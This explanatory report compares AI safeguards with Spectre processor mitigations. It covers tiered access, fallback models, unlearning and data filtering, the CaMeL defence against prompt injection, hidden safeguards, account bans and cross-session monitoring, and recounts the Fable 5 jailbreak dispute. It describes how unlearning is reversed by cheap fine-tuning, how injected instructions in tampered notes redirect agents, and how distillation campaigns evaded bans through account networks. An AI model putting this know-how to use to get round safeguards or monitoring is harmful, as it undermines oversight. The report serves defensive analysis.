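AI developers can separate customers into groups and give each group only the permissions its work needs. In Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing, a program for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company planned the reverse for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. In September, Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,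 cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Vetting matters most in fields where ordinary work resembles misuse. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model is not yet usable for professional biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

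OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity checks for individuals and a separate application route for companies. Customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model. OpenAI may limit that access where it cannot see how customers use the model, for instance when it has agreed not to keep their data. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the scheme as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

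Tiered access adds information about the user that a classifier lacks. But in Anthropic's version, the public still uses a model that has the dangerous capabilities. This resembles a processor before page-table isolation, when only a permission check kept user programs from reading kernel memory mapped into their address space. The separation is therefore only as strong as the public tier's classifiers and the vetting for the restricted tier.

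Anthropic has published results from tests of the classifiers. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent it harmful single-message requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The launch announcement includes no comparable test of the vetting, such as a measure of how often impostors get through.

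There are signs that vetting can fail. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch. The export controls of June 2026 concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A set of government-approved US organizations were the first customers to regain Mythos 5, several days before the public regained Fable 5. A provider can quickly apply a new rule to a short list of known customers, but not to millions of accounts it knows little about.

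### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker Claude model answers it and the user sees a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. The weaker model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than a refusal, and reported that the weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

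For the requests it catches, fallback is closer to page-table isolation than tiered access is. An attacker who fully jailbreaks the weaker model still gets only what that model can do. The protection depends on how much weaker that model is at the task at hand. In the Amazon case, falling back to Opus 4.8 would have withheld nothing, because it was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. After Anthropic retrained its classifier, the safeguards blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

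The hacking tests described above also leave this question open, because Anthropic ran them in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright. They measure what Fable 5 would contribute to an attack, but not what an attacker would get from Fable 5 and its substitute together. Fallback also makes no difference when the classifier misses a request, because the stronger model then answers it.

### Removing knowledge by unlearning or filtering

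A developer could instead make sure the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tries to do this by adjusting the model after training until it performs badly in the unwanted field, but it has a poor record. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned, or briefly trained further, models treated with a leading unlearning method called RMU. Ten examples unrelated to the removed subject brought back most of the hazardous capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, links this weakness to the way one standard method leaves the model's parameters at a sharp low point of the training objective, where a small change in any of many directions undoes the unlearning.

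Filtering removes text on dangerous subjects before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using biology questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Both filters flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents, while the looser one first had a small classifier review some of them. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they could not compare the possible answers, and their general knowledge did not decline.

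The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. That model needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach an unfiltered model's level in biology if its training data had been filtered, compared with 13 million if RMU had been applied after training.

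Even the larger effort costs little money, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing. They also trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences the way chat models learn from text, on data with no viral proteins. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. These figures apply only to an attacker who already has the weights, suitable data and the skill to use them. For a criminal, collecting the right text may well be harder than paying for the computing.

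Newer methods make attacks harder. A model can learn about a subject from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

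*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and suppresses medical knowledge while the model is still learning everything else, by alternating normal training with steps that make the model worse at medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the attack would cost about $1,000. That might deter a casual user who has downloaded an open-weight copy, but it would hardly deter an organized group.

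People who can only use a hosted chat model usually can't retrain it, but they can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from using the abstracts. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, the model may not be adding much. That is less reassuring when the model can combine scattered papers or correct a beginner's mistakes, which multiple-choice questions don't test.

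### Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's tools

Agents are models that can act through tools such as email or file storage. Their main weakness is prompt injection, in which an outsider's text works as a command. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program.

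Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to a client whose address is in some meeting notes, and an outsider has tampered with the notes.

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, fetch the contract, send it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks that record against security rules.

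An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files. If the outsider has replaced the client's address with their own, the quarantined model will probably return the false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a rule against sending confidential files to addresses from untrusted text will stop the email.

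On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several other defences, including one that limits which tools an agent can use and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The paper also applies the design to groups of agents. Each agent treats what it receives through its tools as data, so a planted instruction cannot spread by changing what the next agent does.

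Chrome made the same change of approach. CaMeL does not depend on a model recognizing who wrote a text. Its weaknesses come from its strict boundary. In the example, the rule would also stop an email to a genuine address unless the user approved it. Planning in advance is hard when an agent must decide what to do next from what it reads, such as when it works through a customer's list of complaints. The quarantined model can also still be wrong about content, so a planted sentence may distort a summary even though it can't trigger an action.

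### A boundary inside the model

Tiered access and CaMeL rely on records kept outside the model, such as a list of approved customers or a log of where each value came from. There is no such record for knowledge, which training spreads across billions of parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to create one during training. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each sensitive field to every layer of the model:

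output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the input to that part of the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time. Training on general text always updates the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core works with or without modules. After training, the provider could turn on the virology module for vetted biologists and leave it off for everyone else.

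In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language about as well as filtering did. It produced all five versions of the model with the compute needed for one. It also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, which matters because a developer can't check every document by hand. One biology classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered models were as good in the removed fields as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM models were only as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, apparently because unlabelled virology text still mostly changed the virology module.

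The method resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They have tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, but have not yet tested models further trained to be chat assistants.

They also concede that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Biology has many such overlaps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model without knowledge of toxicology would be less useful for finding such a drug. This problem doesn't arise with page-table isolation, because ordinary programs have no legitimate need to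 read the kernel's memory directly.

A model trained without sensitive material can still use that material if it reads it later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could take advantage of this weakness of filtering by keeping the material in a separate database and letting the model read it only when working for a trusted user. Ordinary access control would then protect the database. This could work for facts such as a laboratory protocol. It would help much less with a skill like finding flaws in software, which a model probably acquires from the same code it learns to program well from.

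## Limiting what attackers can observe and how often they can try

A Spectre attack ends with a timing measurement. In January 2018, browser makers made that measurement harder to take because they needed a defence they could release within days, long before site isolation was ready for every user.

### Coarser clocks in browsers

Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) describes two changes to Firefox. Mozilla limited performance.now(), the function a script calls to read the time, to a precision of 20 microseconds. It also turned off SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a script that run at the same time share memory. Shared memory can serve as a clock if one part keeps adding 1 to a number while another reads that number before and after the event being timed.

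Mozilla's own experiments had confirmed that a web page could use techniques like those in the new attacks to read private information from other sites. It released both changes on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public, and called them a "partial, short-term" mitigation. Microsoft (2018) likewise removed shared memory from its Edge browser and made the clock coarser. On 5 January, Catanzaro (2018) told fellow browser developers in *Meltdown and Spectre attacks* that Chrome was disabling shared memory too.

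### Why a noisy clock only slows the attack

A worse clock adds error to every measurement, but an attacker can repeat the measurement and take the average. Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ. The variances of n such errors add up to nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the typical error of the average is

σ / √n

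In a made-up example, a read from the cache is 0.1 microseconds faster than a read from main memory, and the attacker needs an error of 0.02 microseconds to tell them apart. If the noise, σ, is 1 microsecond, the attacker needs (1 / 0.02)², or 2,500, measurements. If σ is 10 microseconds, the attacker needs 250,000. Ten times the noise therefore means a hundred times as many measurements. At 100 microseconds each, they would take 25 seconds instead of 0.25 seconds.

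Rounding the time gives even less protection than random noise. On a clock that ticks every 20 microseconds, a read lasting 0.1 microseconds usually appears to take no time, but if it starts at a random moment, a tick falls within it about once in 200 tries. For a read twice as long, this happens about once in 100 tries. An attacker can therefore tell the two apart by repeating each read and counting how often a tick falls within it. If the clock is ten times coarser, the attacker needs only about ten times as many tries. Mozilla was also working on "time-fuzzing", which makes the clock's readings less predictable.

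Enough timer noise could still make an attack take longer than the victim keeps the page open. But legitimate scripts use the same clock, and a game or video call that needs an accurate reading immediately can't wait to average thousands of readings.

### Why precise clocks came back

Mozilla hoped from the start to restore shared memory and precise clocks, because they "provide important capabilities to the Web platform", but it wanted to remove the leak closer to its source first.

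Site isolation made this possible in Chrome, because a hostile script with a precise clock would now find little data from other sites in its own process. Some risk remained, since a precise clock also helps with attacks on the kernel or other processes.

### What a blocked request reveals

An attacker probing a chat model wants to know whether its safeguards reacted, and how strongly. A classifier's raw score would show whether a new wording had come closer to getting through, whereas a simple block shows only that the attempt failed.

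According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, when a weaker model answers in the apps, users see a notice naming it. Programmers who use the API, the interface for other software, instead get a refusal with a reason and a category. The card mentions no score, and the probe's readings of the model's internal signals stay on the company's servers. Anyone can read such signals directly in an open-weight model.

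Anthropic's robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards did not compare attackers who could see scores with attackers who could not, so they do not measure how much withholding the scores helps.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it hid one safeguard from the people affected by it. The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or the software that spreads a model's training across many machines. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards.

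*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, quotes the original policy, under which Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic would do this by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small share of its parameters. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed the other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever they triggered, but did not mention the one for these requests.

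Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's later explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. Invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Users who can see each block can look for wording that just avoids it, so the developer needs a wide safety margin. A narrower margin may be enough if users can't tell what triggers a block.

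Researchers objected to the restriction and to its secrecy. Understanding AI reports a fear that the restriction would hold back academic research. The essay's author argued that much AI safety work is close to frontier development, and that friends in the field couldn't tell whether the safeguard would affect them. A researcher who got a poor answer would not know whether Anthropic had weakened it.

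The essay also argued that secrecy would make the classifier worse over time. Users had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers by complaining about false positives, but nobody can report a false positive they don't notice. Anthropic could also widen the safeguard's scope without outsiders knowing. These objections apply even if the safeguard affects few requests, because every user in a neighbouring field has reason to doubt the answers.

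It is less clear how well secrecy would have worked against a determined rival. Two commenters on the essay disagreed about whether a state-backed group would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers, and neither offered a test. One thought it would, but the other doubted it because such a group would never have seen the full-strength answers.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*). Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself and defended it partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want rivals of the United States to use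 Claude to optimize their chips.

In its full statement on the change, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until it had improved the classifiers. It gave no figure for the increase. Another commenter on the essay reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the answer was so good that they would have missed the switch without the notice, which users would not have received under the original policy.

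### Limits, identity checks and bans

A company that hosts a model receives every query and can limit an account, check who owns it, ban it or change the safeguards overnight, whereas a chip maker cannot see what happens on a processor after selling it. Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 depends on this visibility and control. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Slowing an attack therefore helps more with a hosted model than in a browser, where even a slow Spectre attack alerts nobody.

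Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 attempts to find a jailbreak, and each attempt carries a 1% chance that the operator notices and bans the account. An account then lasts 100 attempts on average, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts. If the operator could link all the accounts and ban them together, the attacker would have to make all 2,000 attempts unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Real operators fall between these extremes, linking some accounts and missing others. Even after a ban, the attacker keeps what they have already learned.

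Attackers have used far more than 20 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to train their own models on Claude's answers. The companies made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could reach that number too, so a per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many paying customers.

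The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Anthropic does not report how much the bans slowed the campaigns or raised their cost.

Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect users' identity documents and selfies. After the campaigns, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. But verifying an account's owner doesn't prove who is using the account. Anthropic has seen misuse through stolen business credentials, and a reseller can give many people access through one verified account.

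There is even less evidence on rate limits. Anthropic cautions that participants in its bug bounty for Fable 5's safeguards had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. These restrictions may have contributed to the low number of successes, but Anthropic did not run the same test without them, so their effect is unknown. Ordinary usage limits also do little to stop an attacker with money if users can pay for more use. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and afterwards Anthropic sold them further use as credits.

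### Linking attempts across sessions

Some automated attacks need many attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that these attacks become visible only when an operator examines many requests together.

In the distillation campaigns, a single prompt could look harmless, such as a request for careful data analysis, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to individual researchers.

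Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The detection is good evidence that an operator can connect accounts that were meant to look separate, but it came after the companies had collected millions of answers. Distillation is also easier to spot than most jailbreaking because it needs enormous volume, while a search for a jailbreak might take a few hundred messages. The totals include only the campaigns that Anthropic found.

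An operator has to store requests in order to link them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for organizations whose previous arrangements ruled out storage. Staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic still lost business because of the policy. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise* reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that some banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

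Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise. The records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Any warning goes to the customer's staff. While it prepared this system, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention, temporarily giving up the analysis over time that it considers necessary. These customers are established businesses that Anthropic knows, which lowers the risk, though not the risk from stolen credentials.

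OpenAI had the same difficulty. Its existing checks for customers who allow no storage judged each interaction separately, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives a warning with the type and severity of the problem, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it. OpenAI now includes the system in its developer documentation.

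Neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks its linked monitoring has caught or missed, or how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic lists access controls and later monitoring among Fable 5's layers of defence but does not quantify what either contributes. The public evidence for these layers is therefore much weaker than that for classifiers, which outside testers have attacked for thousands of hours.

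Monitoring across sessions works best against an attacker who has to search for a jailbreak. Someone who receives a finished one may need only one attempt, which leaves the developer little to link. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the whole search on their own machine, where the developer can't observe it, just as a chip maker can't observe a Spectre attack.

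## Finding and repairing new variants after release

People who discover a new way around a processor's mitigations normally tell the manufacturer first and the public months later. Intel explains in its advisories that under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, companies generally publish a flaw only once mitigations are available. During the period of secrecy, called the embargo, chip makers prepare new microcode (the replaceable instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out a program) and operating-system developers change their kernels. Everyone publishes on an agreed day, and someone soon finds another variant.

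AI developers had no agreed routine of this kind in June 2026, when a report of a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

### Gaps in the defences against variant 2

Four processor flaws published in 2025 and 2026 got past defences against variant 2, in which the attacker mistrains the predictor for jumps.

One defence in newer Intel chips is to label each branch prediction with the privilege level of the code that produced it, so that an ordinary program's predictions cannot steer the kernel. Branch Privilege Injection, which researchers at ETH Zurich published on 13 May 2025, makes the chip attach the wrong label. Braun's *CPU Security Vulnerabilities* dates the group's work to September 2024 and reports that the flaw affects all Intel processors from 2018 onwards. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) announced that the company was strengthening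 its hardware mitigations through microcode. Xen Project's *Xen Security Notice 3 (CVE-2024-45332) Intel Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that no software mitigation existed, so owners depended on an update from their computer's manufacturer. Intel also credits several of its own employees with related findings, so the outside report covered only part of the problem.

Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam described Training Solo in the same month, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Their attacks get the kernel's own code to mistrain the predictor, so the predictions are harmful even though they are all labelled correctly. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Intel releases urgent patches for new Spectre variant* (2025), the attacks work even with flawless isolation between privilege levels, which experts had believed stopped such training completely. Branch Privilege Injection came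 from an error in how Intel built a defence, which Intel could correct, whereas Training Solo showed that the defence rested on a wrong assumption about where the mistraining would come from.

VMScape concerns rented virtual machines. The ETH Zurich group tested how well processors separate a virtual machine's predictions from those of its host computer. On every AMD Zen chip, the predictor could not distinguish the two, according to the summary reproduced by Openwall (2025). Linux's protections against variant 2 at this boundary did not cover the ordinary host program that manages the virtual machine. The researchers read that program's memory at 32 bytes per second, so copying a customer's 32-byte disk encryption key would take one second, not counting preparation.

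The chip makers decided that software could repair VMScape without new microcode. The repair clears the branch predictor after a virtual machine hands back control and before the managing program runs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and AMD made it public on 11 September. Ubuntu released fixed kernels between 30 October and 11 November, according to the timeline in its *VMSCAPE* (2025). Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for seven to nine weeks before Ubuntu's users could install the repair.

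Researchers at MIT found the fourth flaw, Interrupt Injection, reported it to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026, and published in August. On an AMD machine with all of Linux's default variant 2 mitigations turned on, their program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy, according to The Hacker News. It found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts. If the accuracy applies to each byte independently, a 32-byte key would be read without error only about 7% of the time, so an attacker would have to read it repeatedly and compare the results. AMD and the Linux developers have since released a fix. Intel confirmed the behaviour but did not think it warranted a fix, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026).

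Within a week, on 11 August, Intel (2026) issued microcode for another speculative execution flaw that could leak information through wrongly forwarded data.

### How the US government came to restrict Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

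On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about a report by its researchers. At least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

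Accounts of the report differ more in tone than in substance. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped negotiate international export rules for security tools. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said that the researchers had asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but, after several manual steps, produced scripts for testing whether a patch worked. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Her description is consistent with the exploit code that Anthropic later acknowledged, since a common way to test a patch is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works. The same script could help someone attack a system that has not installed the patch.

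On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

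### What each side said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

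Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and that new releases would essentially halt at every leading developer if one narrow finding justified a recall. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

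Whether Anthropic could comply with the order therefore depends on what the government wanted blocked. A developer can block one reported jailbreak technique, as Anthropic did within weeks, but nobody knows how to block every jailbreak. Sacks described a request to block one technique, while Anthropic treated the order as a requirement to block them all.

The government also had concerns beyond the Amazon report. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was more capable than Mythos. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a worry about who might obtain the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never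 raised this with it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

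More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Some export-control lawyers and other specialists doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to impose the controls, because customers use such a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions but criticized the lack of clear rules.

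The signatories use these tools in their work and had an interest in getting them back. But the evidence on the Amazon technique favours their position, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. The government's broader worry remains that if researchers could get past part of the safeguards within two days of release, a hostile state with more time might find a more serious bypass. Neither the Amazon report nor Anthropic's replication tests could rule that out.

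### The retrained classifier and the end of the controls

By 18 June the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for assessing risk, according to the Miami Herald. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had concluded that suitable safeguards against diversion were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

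Meanwhile Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier to recognize the Amazon researchers' technique. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker would need about 100 tries for each success. The 99% figure applies only to this technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

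The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic would work with the government on protocols for these and future models and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

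According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both were that strong, the new classifier probably changed overall protection very little. It closed one known gap, and the two weeks of joint work gave officials a closer look at the rest of the safeguards. The restrictions may have ended as much because of that access as because of the repair.

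### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic and the government had argued about severity without a shared way to measure it. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: none or informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

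- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? Output that only an expert could sort into right and wrong scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.
- **Breadth.** How many kinds of target or task does the same technique work on? A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack?
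- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a repair will take a long time.

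Software security has for years had a comparable system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and sorts them into bands from none to critical. Its base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and how much damage it does. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45332* (2025) lists Branch Privilege Injection at 5.7. VMScape scores 6.5, and both fall in the medium band. CVSS also allows adjustments for whether a working attack exists and for the user's own circumstances, but the base score does not depend on whether other products have equally serious flaws.

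Capability gain depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, it would be doing the same thing, but the capability gain and the CJS level would both be zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

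Severity also depends on how easy a technique is to discover, so a technique's rating might rise as it spreads and then drop to CJS-0 once ordinary tools provide the same capabilities.

By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score at or near zero for capability gain, since weaker models matched everything Fable 5 had done. The scale supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, and Anthropic led the draft, so others should examine it. The baseline is also a weakness, because if several developers release equally dangerous models at about the same time, each can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the others already make possible. The score would fall while the danger to the public stayed the same or grew. CVSS avoids this problem because it measures damage directly.

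Developers and officials could also still disagree about the first scores. An assessor has to test the other tools to rate capability gain, but mostly needs to understand the flaw itself to score a processor flaw for CVSS.

When Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots that led to a more basic dispute, over whether they showed a jailbreak at all. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that persistent prompting had overcome only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers. It added that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only publicly available information. If so, the capability gain on the CJS scale would again be zero, whether or not the technique counts as a jailbreak.

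### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

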